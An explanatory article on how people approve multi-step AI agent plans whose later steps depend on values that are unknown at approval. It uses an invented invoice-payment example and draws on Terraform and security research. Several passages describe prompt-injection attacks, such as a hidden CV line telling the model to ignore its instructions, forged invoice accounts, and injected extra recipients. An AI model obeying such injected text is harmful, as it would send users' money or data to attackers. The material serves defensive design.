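# Approving multi-step AI agent plans whose later steps depend on earlier results

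## Plans, steps and approvals

In plan approval, a person reviews the steps an AI agent proposes before it does anything and decides once whether the whole list may go ahead. An AI agent here is a language model connected to other software, so it can search a mailbox, change a file or send a payment as well as produce text. Plan approval spares the person a series of separate questions. However, later steps often depend on information that only earlier steps can supply, such as the amount on an invoice nobody has opened yet, and the person has to decide without it.

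### Tools, arguments and results

A language model on its own only outputs text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains how that text leads to action. A *tool* is functionality that a developer tells the model about, such as a function that fetches the weather. A *tool call* is a response in which the model requests a tool, and the *arguments* are the values it puts into the request. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns a call to the weather tool with Paris as the location argument. The tool runs and produces a *tool result*, say 25 degrees. The result goes back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another tool call.

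The model only requests calls, and the surrounding application controls whether they run, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The application can therefore hold a call, show it to a person and run it only if they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a similar review, which pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to the answer.

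### Choosing each action, or planning first

An agent is this exchange run in a loop. In the simplest version, the model picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. The best-known design of this kind is ReAct (short for "reason and act"), from 2022. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a trivia question about whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood have the same nationality. A ReAct agent searches for Derrickson, reads the result, works out that it now needs to look up Wood, searches again and answers. An agent that plans in advance writes down both searches before running either.

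Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, split the plan-first agent into a planner, usually a strong model, and an executor, which carries out the steps and can be a cheaper model or ordinary code. They acknowledge that a ReAct agent can adapt its next step to a surprising result, while a fixed plan cannot, which does harm if the plan was flawed and the system has no way to replan.

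A plan-first agent can show the approver a list of steps before it starts, but the list lacks details that depend on earlier results, such as the amount of a payment. A step-by-step agent has the amount by the time it proposes the payment, but it has no list to show in advance.

Early plan-first systems were designed to save money and time, before anyone thought much about approval. Their plans already had gaps where later steps depended on results that weren't available yet. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had a model write its entire plan before any tool returned anything. Across six public benchmarks, with a GPT-3.5 model, this used 64% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. Kim and colleagues reported answers up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct because independent steps could run in parallel. Nobody in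 either experiment read the plan to decide whether to allow it.

### A plan with holes in it

A constructed example makes the holes easier to see; the companies and the figures are invented. A user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and to email a summary to the finance lead. The agent proposes a *plan*, meaning an ordered list of steps, each with a tool and its arguments:

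| Step | Fixed when the user approves | Known only during the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find the invoices in the mailbox | The supplier names and the month | Nothing |
| 2. Read the amount and bank account from each | Which details to read | Which invoices, and how many |
| 3. Look up each supplier's account in the company register | The supplier names | Nothing |
| 4. Pay each invoice | That the action is a payment | The amounts, the accounts and the number of payments |
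| 5. Send the summary | The recipient | The text |

An *open value* is an argument that is unknown at approval and filled in during the run. A step is *dependent* if it has at least one open value, or if an earlier result determines whether or how many times it runs. Steps 2, 4 and 5 are dependent. Step 3 is not, because its arguments are the three names in the user's request and the agent could run it before opening the mailbox.

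Step 4 depends on a number that does not exist yet, so the planner writes a placeholder for it, in effect "the amount found in step 2". Xu and colleagues gave each step a numbered token for its result, which later steps could refer to. Kim and colleagues used $1 and $2 in the same way. To find how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to pass Apple's, their planner lists two searches and then a calculation on their results, $1 and $2. When the searches finish, a separate component replaces the placeholders with the real figures. This component only copies values, so it does not need a language model.

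Costa and colleagues describe a variant in which the model never sees the value. It works with a variable name, and the software looks up the contents at the time of the call. Someone reading the plan beforehand can't see the value either, and has to approve or reject the plan before the software looks it up.

A better-written plan can close some of the holes, but not all of them. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) includes a planner prompt that requires a plan to leave the executor "ZERO judgment calls", with the exact tool, the exact arguments and what to do with the result in every step. However the prompt is worded, a planner cannot give the exact amount on an unread invoice. It can at most give an exact rule for where the amount will come from. The requirement is still a useful test, and the invoice plan fails it even apart from the missing amounts. Steps 2 and 3 each yield a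 bank account for each supplier, but step 4 does not specify which account gets the money or what happens if the two differ.

A placeholder is enough when the run only has to carry a value from one step to another. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response solve it regardless of the data, and *data dependent* otherwise. Their example of a data-dependent request is to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent cannot determine which tools it will need until it has read the list. Paying three ordinary invoices is nearly data independent until an account fails to match, because the right next action then depends on what the agent found.

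Some systems handle such cases by replanning. In Kim and colleagues' design, the planner can take intermediate results and write a new set of tasks. This is sensible, but a person who approved only the first set has not seen the tasks that now run.

### Why people are asked at all

Agents ask for approval because some actions do damage that is hard to undo, and because nobody can yet rely on the model to choose well every time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that deployed agents rely on human confirmation for consequential actions, to guard against both attacks and the model's own mistakes. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for instance, makes read-only calls by itself and has the user approve the others. Del Rosario and colleagues want execution to pause for explicit approval before any critical or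 irreversible action, including financial transactions. By that standard, a person must approve step 4 whatever happens in the other steps.

Asking people for approval also has drawbacks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, admitted often approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. This is one person's account, but it is probably familiar to many people who have handled repeated permission requests.

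Approving the whole plan at once takes less effort than approving each step, and it lets the person see where the work is heading before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, treats drafting a plan with the agent as a form of oversight, partly because it makes later checking easier.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes both styles in one browser agent. In the older side panel's manual mode, Claude drafts a plan with the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user clicks "Approve plan", Claude works within that plan but still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. In the newer panel's manual mode, there is no plan to approve, and Claude asks before each action. Anthropic bars purchases and financial transactions in every mode, so Claude in Chrome could not do the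 invoice run.

### Prompt injection

People who design these approvals worry most about *prompt injection*, which is text in the data an agent reads, written to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. Unlike a database, which can keep commands separate from data, a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's text. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

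The invoices in the example come from outside the company, so the agent reads strangers' text in step 2 and moves money in step 4. Fixing the plan beforehand gives some protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. The plan sets the recipient but leaves the body of the email blank. Malicious text in the calendar cannot add an action or change the recipient, but it can make the body say whatever the attacker likes. The invoice plan leaves the amount and the account blank, and a thief would want to choose both. A thief may not need a prompt injection, since the agent would also copy a false account number from an invoice that contains no instructions to the model.

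### Trusted and untrusted data

One technical response is to label each piece of data according to where it came from. The software carries the label along whenever it copies or combines the data. The label answers the question that *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases as "what sources influenced this data?" The simplest scheme, which Kolluri and colleagues set out, has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, or in symbols T ⊔ U = U. This rule is deliberately cautious, so a summary drawn from nine trusted records and one stranger's email counts as untrusted throughout.

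Someone still has to decide which sources to label as trusted, and published papers differ on this. *AgentSecBench* (2026) treats the system's policy and the user's request as trusted and all tool outputs as untrusted. Costa and colleagues label tool outputs by their source, so results from a corporate database are trusted and results from the public web are not. The invoices are untrusted under both schemes, but the company register is trusted only under the second. This difference matters in step 3, because a check against the register provides little assurance if the register itself is untrusted.

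Labels let software decide which calls may run without a person. Under the stricter of two policies in Kolluri and colleagues, a consequential call runs only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context and the arguments that need to be trusted are trusted. The user asked for payments, but the amounts come from the invoices, so a policy that requires trusted amounts will block all three payments or send them to a person. A person can also change an untrusted label by *endorsement*, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as allowing selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. Endorsing an invoice is a separate decision from approving the payment that uses it.

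A label shows where data came from, not whether it is correct. Alder's invoice is untrusted but may be completely correct, and a trusted register may still list an account that a supplier closed last year.

### What the run finds

Suppose the user reads the five steps, finds them reasonable and approves them. The agent opens the mailbox and finds one invoice from each supplier. Alder's is for 1,180 euros and Cedar's is for 2,310 euros, and both bank accounts match the register. Birch's is for 940 euros, but its bank account differs from the one in the register. Birch may have changed banks, someone may have mistyped a digit, or the invoice may be fraudulent. The three payments total 4,430 euros, a figure the user had not seen when approving the plan.

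*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. Here even a careful user could not have caught the error, because the argument did not exist when the user approved the plan. The summary in step 5 does not help either, because the finance lead receives it after the money has gone. The paper calls it notification, rather than control, when people are told about an irreversible action after it has happened.

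The user approved the plan before any of these values existed, so it is unclear which payments the approval covers. Designers of approval processes can address this in three main ways, separately or in combination. With *re-approval*, the agent pauses before a dependent step, shows the user the values it has found and waits for a further decision. With a *parameter envelope*, the user sets limits when approving the plan, such as a maximum amount, and open values within those limits need no further decision. With *halting on divergence*, the agent continues under the original approval but stops if the run differs from the plan in its tools, order, number of steps, values or assumed conditions.

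## What approval of a plan covers

To decide whether the user's approval covers the 940 euros for Birch, a reviewer needs to know exactly what the plan left open. They can work this out on paper before the run, using the same method for any plan.

### Marking up a plan

The reviewer goes through the plan one argument at a time and gives each argument one of these marks:

- **Fixed:** the plan contains the value itself.
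- **Computed:** the plan contains a rule that produces the value from an earlier result.
- **Left to the model:** the plan contains neither a value nor a rule, so the model will choose during the run.

The reviewer then marks every branch, meaning a point where an earlier result decides whether a step runs or which step comes next, and every loop whose length depends on an earlier result. The invoice plan looks like this:

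| Step | Fixed | Computed | Left to the model | Branches and loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find the invoices | Supplier names, month | None | None | None |
| 2. Read each invoice | Details to read | Which invoices: all those from step 1 | None | Loop: one reading per invoice |
| 3. Look up accounts in the register | Supplier names | None | None | None (always three look-ups) |
| 4. Pay each invoice | That the action is a payment | Amount: the amount from step 2 | Account: from the invoice or from the register | Loop: one payment per invoice. Missing branch: what to do if the accounts differ |
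| 5. Send the summary | Recipient | None | Text | None |

It is easy to mark an argument as computed when its rule is too vague. A good test is whether two careful people with the same earlier results would always get the same value. "The amount from step 2" passes if an invoice shows a single amount, but fails if it shows a net amount, the tax and a total, as many invoices do. "The total due, including tax" would pass in both cases.

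Missing branches are harder to spot because they aren't written in the plan. The reviewer can look for two steps that produce the same kind of value, such as steps 2 and 3, which both produce an account, and ask what happens if the values differ. For every search, the reviewer can also ask what happens if it finds nothing, or more than expected. For example, a mailbox might contain both Alder's invoice and a reminder with the same invoice attached, so a plan that pays once for each invoice it finds could pay Alder twice.

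### Approving a function

The marks correspond to a simple piece of mathematics. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the results of the steps. Step i calls a tool tᵢ with arguments

aᵢ = fᵢ(r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where fᵢ is whatever turns the earlier results into arguments. If an argument is fixed, fᵢ gives the same value for it whatever the results are. If it is computed, fᵢ is the rule in the plan. If it is left to the model, the model itself plays the part of fᵢ. Nobody can read that function in advance, and it may give different answers on different runs even when the results are the same.

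If R is the set of all results that the earlier steps could return, approving step i means approving every call in the set

Cᵢ = { tᵢ(fᵢ(r)) : r ∈ R }

If the plan has a branch, the set of possible calls also includes making no call. If it has a loop, each member of the set is a list of calls, and the lists can vary in length. So the person approves a function and all the calls it could produce, and only one member of the set happens when the plan runs.

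For step 4, the set of calls includes the three payments that total 4,430 euros. It also includes forty payments that total a million, because the plan doesn't limit the number of invoices or the amount on each. It helps to ask what the worst call in each step's set would be. In step 4, any amount of money could go to any account. In step 5, the email could contain any text but can go only to the finance lead, so the worst outcome is a misleading or indiscreet message to a colleague.

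A bad call can come from a bad function or a bad input. A reviewer can tell from the plan that a function calculates the payment without tax, but can't tell from it that an invoice is forged.

### Three ways to read the approval

People can mean different things when they click "approve", and at least three readings are plausible.

On the *literal reading*, the approval covers only the values that the person saw. This is the safest reading, but it means that approving step 4 has no effect. Alder's invoice is genuine, its account matches the register and the user explicitly asked the agent to pay it, but the approval does not cover the payment because the amount, 1,180 euros, was not in the plan. Any dependent step would need a second decision, however trivial the missing value.

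Under the *rule reading*, approval covers any value that the stated rule produces. This gives the right result for Alder's real invoice, where the missing rule about accounts doesn't matter because both sources give the same account. But if Alder's bookkeeper had typed an extra zero, the approval would cover 11,800 euros, because the rule is to pay the amount on the invoice. The user would surely have refused that payment. The rule reading also doesn't determine whether approval covers arguments left to the model, such as the choice between Birch's two accounts.

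On the *purpose reading*, the approval covers any value that serves the request. This would rule out the extra zero, provided that the agent notices it, since the user wanted to pay what the company owes. But suppose that the Birch invoice arrived with a friendly email explaining that Birch has changed banks. Paying the new account serves the request if the email is true, but not if a thief wrote it. The agent has to decide which before it pays, and if it believes the email, it will conclude that the approval covers the payment. The approval was supposed to guard against the agent's misjudgements, but on this reading its scope depends on the agent's judgement.

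The rule reading is probably the best basis for an approval process, because ordinary software can check before each call whether a value follows from a written rule. The agent can still use the plan's purpose as a reason to refuse. If it thinks a payment of 11,800 euros looks wrong, it should stop, even though the rule permits the payment. But it should not use the purpose to permit something that no rule covers. So when a consequential step leaves an argument to the model, as step 4 does, approval of the plan does not cover the value the model chooses.

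### Filling in and enlarging

Researchers who study prompt injection have encountered the same problem. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), by a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns which file to send only after searching for it. The researchers call using the file's identifier in the email *runtime instantiation*, or filling in, because the search result supplies a value that the approved task needs. But the result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. Obeying it would be *authority expansion*, or enlarging, because the result would add a recipient the user never chose.

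The agent reacted to the search result in both cases, so a defence that blocks every reaction to outside text would also stop the email to Alice. The researchers' principle is that information found during a run may supply objects, identifiers and facts for an existing task, but may not by itself add operations, targets, recipients, permissions or outside effects that the user did not authorise.

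A reviewer can apply this by removing the results from the proposed call and checking what remains. Without the search result, the email to Alice is still an instruction to send her the quarterly report, with only the file missing. Nothing remains of the other email, because both the action and the recipient came from the search result.

The researchers compare each call with the user's request. Under plan approval, a call can also be compared with the plan, and it can fit one but not the other. If the agent paid Alder by company credit card through a website, it would be doing what the user asked in a way the user had not approved.

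Some cases remain unclear, and the invoice run contains several of them:

- **Amounts.** The figure on Alder's invoice looks like a fact that completes an existing task. But in SARA, the authorisation system that the researchers built on this distinction, a result that counts only as data cannot by itself establish a new amount, and nobody had given an amount before the agent read the invoice. An invoice is also a stranger's request for an action, complete with a sum and an account, so a strict application of the principle might block the very payment that the user asked for.
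- **Recipients.** The user named Birch as a recipient, so a new account for Birch could count as a detail filled in. It could also count as a new recipient, since the bank sends the money to whoever holds the account. The second view is safer, because an approval that covers any account presented under Birch's name also covers a thief's.
- **Size.** The distinction concerns the kind of effect and has no obvious place for degree. A payment of 11,800 euros to Alder has the same operation and recipient as one of 1,180 euros.
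- **Delegated decisions.** The researchers set aside cases where a user tells the agent to carry out whatever instructions an outside text contains, because that user has deliberately handed over the decision. They include cases where outside text determines only data or objects and the user's request still constrains the action. A request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app falls somewhere between the two. The user does want the agent to follow the list, but presumably not an entry that tells it to email the payroll to a stranger.

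The difference between filling in an approved plan and enlarging it is clearest when the user has named the action and the recipient and left only the object blank. If the plan involves money, the designer has to decide in advance whether the agent may fill in an amount, and up to what limit.

### How Terraform handles unknown values

People who manage computer infrastructure have been approving incomplete plans for years. Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks and other resources to match a written configuration. It prints a plan, asks the user to approve it and then carries it out, which HashiCorp calls *applying* the plan.

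Some values can't appear in the plan. For instance, a cloud service may assign an ID to a server only when it creates the server. HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* explains that Terraform uses a placeholder for such a value and prints it as "(known after apply)". An unknown value can also make other values unknown. Adding a known value to an unknown one gives an unknown result. If a data look-up has an unknown input, Terraform postpones it until the apply stage, so its results are unknown too.

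HashiCorp has exact rules for what may change after the user approves. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, Terraform plans each change twice. It makes the initial plan before asking the user, when some inputs are still missing. It makes the final plan after the user accepts, once the changes that this one depends on have happened and their results are available. Terraform then compares the plans:

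- A value that was known in the initial plan must be identical in the final plan.
- A value that was unknown in the initial plan may take any value of the right type, such as any text or any number, or it may stay unknown until Terraform makes the change.

After the change, the actual values must match the final plan in the same way, and none may remain unknown. If a known value differs from the plan, Terraform reports a "Provider produced inconsistent result" error, as HashiCorp's *Plan modification* explains. (A *provider* is the plug-in that connects Terraform to a particular service.) For historical reasons, providers built with Terraform's original development kit do not trigger some of the errors from these checks.

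In effect, Terraform applies the literal reading to values it has shown and the rule reading to the rest, where the rules are the expressions in the configuration. According to a reply in *Count indexes references correlation*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, Terraform evaluates all of these expressions again during apply, using the results of the earlier changes. For values not yet shown, the user has approved a function, in the sense described above, and Terraform works out its value later.

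Terraform is stricter about loops. A configuration can use for_each to create one resource for each item in a collection. According to HashiCorp's *for_each reference*, Terraform returns an error if it can't determine the items that identify those resources before it performs any remote operation. The number of resources is therefore fixed when the user approves the plan, even if many of their details are not. This rule covers only whole resources, so the number of repeated blocks inside a single resource can still be unknown until the apply stage.

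By this standard, Terraform would reject step 4 of the invoice plan. The number of payments is unknown until the agent searches the mailbox, and that search is part of the run the user is being asked to approve.

Terraform can also put bounds on an unknown value. HashiCorp's *Wire Format for Terraform Objects and Associated Values* lists four kinds:

| Bound on the unknown value | A comparable bound in the invoice plan |
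| --- | --- |
| It is definitely not empty (in Terraform's terms, not null) | Every payment has an account |
| It is text that begins with a given prefix | The account number begins with a given country code |
| It is a number above a minimum, below a maximum, or both | The amount is above zero and below a ceiling |
| It is a collection with a minimum or maximum length | There are at most three invoices |

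A provider that puts such a bound in a plan must respect it when applying the change. The bounds are optional, and HashiCorp added them so that Terraform could work out more during planning and catch some errors sooner. They still show that a plan can limit a value that isn't yet known, and that software can enforce the limit during the run.

A Terraform run can fail after the user has approved the plan, because Terraform may not detect that an unknown value is unsuitable until the apply stage. A plan can also list more changes than Terraform makes. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes, of which Terraform made only one. The other depended on data that Terraform had to read again during the run, and the data had not changed.

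Users can also save a plan to a file and run it later. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing the saved file to Terraform counts as approval, even if the user hasn't read the plan, so Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation, even before deleting resources. Terraform does check that the plan isn't out of date. A reply in another forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that the file records which version of the infrastructure's saved state the plan was based on, and that Terraform compares it with the latest version before applying the plan.

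An agent designer can copy most of this, including the exact match for known values, the marked placeholders, the bounds and the ban on loops of unknown length. Letting an unknown value be anything of the right type is more dangerous to copy. It works well enough in Terraform because the unknown value is often an ID or similar from the user's own cloud provider, which has no reason to falsify it. The unknown values in step 4 come from people who want money, and a forged account number would still have the right type.

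### What agent products authorise

The makers of agent products describe plan approval differently. Some say it covers the places the agent may go, some a general level of permission, and some the steps listed in the plan.

In Claude in Chrome's older side panel, the user approves a plan that names websites and an approach, and must approve any further website separately. Claude also needs permission before it deviates from the plan, but Anthropic doesn't define a deviation. If Claude copies a figure from one approved site into a form on another, it stays on the approved sites, but the user has never seen the figure. Claude still asks before entering potentially sensitive information, which would catch some of these cases. Anthropic also forbids Claude in Chrome to carry out instructions from emails or web content. This rule blocks some of the enlarging described above, regardless of the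 plan.

Two people can approve the same plan in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and authorise different things, because they also choose a level of permission when they approve it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the permission mode determines which actions Claude can take without asking. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. When users approve a plan, they choose whether to use auto mode, accept file edits automatically, or review each edit manually. If they choose to accept edits automatically, Claude can create and change files in the working folder without asking, and can also run common file commands, including the one that deletes files.

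xAI's coding agent has a similar arrangement of modes. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. The same control that selects plan mode also leads to an automatic mode and one called "Always-approve". xAI recommends plan mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for obvious fixes.

fal, a company that hosts image and video models, ties approval to steps. Its agent presents a numbered plan card, and clicking "Run plan" starts all the remaining steps. The user can choose the model for a step, and the agent may not replace that choice. This turns an argument that was left to the agent into a fixed one. The user can also put a checkpoint on any step, and the agent cannot pass it without approval. Spending caps work separately from the checkpoints.

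fal doesn't explain how approval applies to values that appear during the run. If one step produces an image and the next step edits it, the user has approved the edit before seeing the image, unless there is a checkpoint between them. fal also uses up each checkpoint approval once, so that the same step does not ask twice. That is convenient for a single action, but fal doesn't explain what happens when a step repeats with different values. If one approval covered the whole of step 4, approving Alder's payment would release Birch's as well.

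Obvious' *Plans & Approval Workflows* (2026) describes a more detailed version of the same idea. Obvious, which makes an AI agent for research and analysis, lets the user set a gate on each objective in a plan. The agent can stop before or after the objective, but by default it doesn't stop. The user can also allow, review or block particular kinds of action, such as sending messages. Work begins as soon as the user approves the plan. If the user sets a time limit on a gate and doesn't answer in time, the agent follows the fallback the user chose when approving the plan, so a choice made before the run can replace a decision the user was meant to make during it.

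Payments need "stop before", because "stop after" would pause the run too late. According to Obvious, the user then sees the name of the task, the step that is waiting and the type of approval it needs. This list doesn't include the values the agent has found. If the card for step 4 showed only those items, the user would learn that the agent was ready to pay the invoices, but not that it was about to send 940 euros to an account that isn't in the register.

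## Preparing a plan so that fewer values are open

Step 4 of the invoice plan has so many open values because the agent asks for approval before it has opened the mailbox. A designer can have the agent collect some of these values before it asks, and can narrow the possibilities for the others.

### Reading before asking

Steps 1 to 3 only look things up and send no money or messages. If the agent runs them first, it can then ask the user to approve this:

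| Step | What the user sees | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay Alder | 1,180 euros, to the account on both the invoice and the register | Nothing |
| Pay Birch | 940 euros, with one account on the invoice and another in the register | Which account to pay, if any |
| Pay Cedar | 2,310 euros, to the account on both the invoice and the register | Nothing |
| Send the summary | The recipient | The text |

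The original plan left six things open: which invoices the agent would read, how many there were, the amounts, the accounts, the number of payments and the text of the summary. The new plan leaves only Birch's account and the text of the summary open. The user can resolve the first by phoning Birch, instead of leaving it for the model to fill in. The user can also see that the payments total 4,430 euros, or 3,490 without Birch.

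An agent that reads the user's mail to prepare a plan does so before the user has agreed to anything, and rejecting the plan can't undo that. Some reads also send data out. For example, the address an agent requests when it fetches a web page can contain private information. Early reading is therefore safest inside the user's own systems.

It also means that if the model that reads the invoices then writes the payment steps, an attacker can influence the plan before the user sees it, through a prompt injection in an invoice. The user might notice a fourth payment to a stranger, but it would be better to prevent the invoice from adding one. Some designs, described below, do this by fixing the steps before anything reads the invoices.

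### Splitting the task into two plans

When an early step has effects of its own, or its result decides what the agent should do next, the designer can split the task into two plans that the user approves separately. In the to-do list example from the first section, the first plan only reads the list. The second names an action for each entry, so the user can remove the one that emails the payroll to a stranger. The split comes after the results arrive and before the first consequential action that uses them, which in the invoice run is between steps 3 and 4.

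Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested something close to this by dividing each of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel and banking, into a conversation of two to five requests. They drew a graph of which steps needed which results, then split a task only where a result or a condition fed a later action or answer. They kept a search together with the choice made from it. Their agent completed 52.6% of the tasks as single requests and 60.8% when the tasks were divided.

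The paper warns that comparing these two versions of the tasks does not isolate one cause. The divided requests also tell the agent where each stage ends, which probably makes planning easier. The experiment included no approvals, so it does not show how much extra work a second approval would be.

Data passed from the first plan to the second needs careful handling. In an example from the same paper, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and keep the details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An attacker's account number in Monday's invoice would carry over into Tuesday's payment. Girrens and Wang's system stores each result with a label for how far to trust it, and gives the model that writes Tuesday's plan only a description of the result. Showing that model the stored values as well raised task completion by just 3.4 percentage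 points, so it can usually write the second plan without them.

### Values that go out of date

A value that the agent reads early may be wrong by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent reads the invoices at nine, a colleague pays Cedar by hand at eleven, and the user approves the three payments at noon. Cedar then receives 2,310 euros twice, even though the approved plan specified the payment exactly.

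Software can guard against values changing after approval by reading them again just before each payment and stopping the payment if they differ from what the user approved. The second read doesn't reopen a value, because it can only confirm the approved figure or block the payment. Terraform uses the same principle when it checks that a saved plan is not out of date.

The designer still has to choose what to check. Somebody may have paid Cedar's invoice, Cedar may have withdrawn it, or the register may now list a different account. Opening the invoice again would not have helped, because the amount on it had not changed. The plan therefore needs a new step that checks the payment records. Something could still change in the short time between the last check and the payment. An accounting system that rejects a second payment for the same invoice number would still prevent a duplicate payment.

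Some systems tend to reuse old results. Girrens and Wang instruct their planning model to use a stored result if a suitable one exists, and not to call a tool again just to get the same data. This is efficient, and it does no harm for an invoice that has already arrived. But a payment made on Tuesday could use an account number read from a register on Monday, even if the register has changed since. Anyone copying the design should mark which values can change and have the software read those again.

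### Restricting what a step may return

If the agent can't read a value before asking for approval, the plan can still specify what kind of value it will be. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails the details to an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At most, a malicious file can be counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a real one. Since each model reads only one file, the malicious file can't affect the answers about the others.

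Step 2 of the invoice plan could have similar restrictions:

| Value | What the step may return | What a forged invoice could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Alder, Birch or Cedar | Pass for an invoice from any of the three |
| Due date | A date | Bring a payment forward or delay it |
| Amount | A number above zero | Ask for any sum |
| Account | "Same as the register" or "different" | Hold up a payment |

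The account row makes the most difference. Ordinary software compares the invoice with the register and passes on only whether they match. If they match, the agent pays the account in the register. Otherwise, it doesn't pay. A thief who forges an invoice can no longer choose where the money goes. The restriction also adds the branch that the original plan lacked, so Birch's 940 euros would be held for a person to review.

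Restricting a value's type still allows a wrong value of the right type, such as 11,800 instead of 1,180. Only a limit on the amount would stop that error. Restricting the type also discards any information the designer did not foresee. If Birch had written "we have changed banks, please call us to confirm" on its invoice, the agent would return only "different" and the user would never see the note.

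Free text, such as the summary in step 5, is harder to restrict. For an assistant that compares job applicants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model write a sentence with blanks, such as one for years of experience, without ever seeing the CVs. A program then fills in the blanks. The invoice summary could work the same way: "Paid ___ invoices, total ___ euros. Held back: ___." If the blanks accept only numbers and supplier names, the user can approve the wording in advance, and no sentence from an invoice can end up in the email.

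### Fixing the steps before reading any results

A model that writes the whole plan before seeing any result needs to know the type and format of what each tool returns, because it must write instructions for handling results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a result first and then work out how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks, one of them AgentDojo, left out this information. The researchers had to add full descriptions of what each tool returns before agents that plan in advance could complete a reasonable number of tasks. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for a developer.

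In the simplest such design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call *plan-then-execute*, the agent commits to a fixed list of tool calls before it processes any untrusted data. Del Rosario and colleagues add that each step should have access only to the tool it needs. If one step calculates a total and the next emails it, a prompt injection that arrives during the calculation can't send an email, because the email tool isn't available yet.

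Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, makes the plan precise enough for software to check. It handles each request as follows:

1. It gives a planning model the user's request, the list of tools and descriptions of any stored results, but not the results themselves.
2. The model writes a complete plan in a small, purpose-built language. There are six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, have a separate model process some text, show something to the user, branch on a condition, and repeat some steps for every item in a collection.
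3. Software checks that the plan is well formed, for example that no step uses a value before another step has produced it.
4. Software follows labels for trust and confidentiality through the plan and compares them with what each tool is allowed to receive. If even one argument is less trusted than the tool requires, SPA rejects the whole plan.
5. An interpreter carries out the plan exactly as written. It is ordinary software with no language model in control, and it cannot add, remove or reorder steps. SPA then stores the results with their labels.

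A failure at any stage ends the request. The planning model gets one attempt and receives neither the results of the steps nor the reason for a rejection. The results could carry an attacker's text to the model, and if it were given the reason for a rejection, it could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until SPA accepted it.

The language is *declarative*, meaning that a plan lists steps and the values they use and contains no general-purpose code. A condition can do little more than compare two values or test whether one exists, and arguments can't contain arithmetic. These limits are designed so that the software can determine from the plan's text which results reach which tools. The separate model that processes text has no tools, and SPA treats its output as no more trustworthy than its input.

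*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., March 2025) describes CaMeL, an earlier and better-known design of this type. One model turns the user's request into a program and never receives the data that the program handles. A second model interprets untrusted text but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy about which values it accepts.

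CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises this choice because several of Python's features make programs hard to analyse before they run. CaMeL applies its policies to individual calls during the run, so it may have carried out several steps before it blocks one. SPA finds the same kind of problem before any step runs. This suits an approval process better because the user never has to approve a plan that SPA would reject. As Girrens and Wang acknowledge, though, CaMeL's separate policies can express requirements that SPA's single rule can't, but each policy then has to be correct.

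### What a fixed sequence guarantees

In all three designs, the model finishes writing the plan before anything reads a result, so a result cannot add a step, replace a tool or change the order of the steps.

A result can still determine whatever the plan leaves open, including which branch runs and how often a loop repeats. It can also change arguments, as in the calendar example in the first section, which can do damage even when the listed tools look harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A prompt injection could still lead it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

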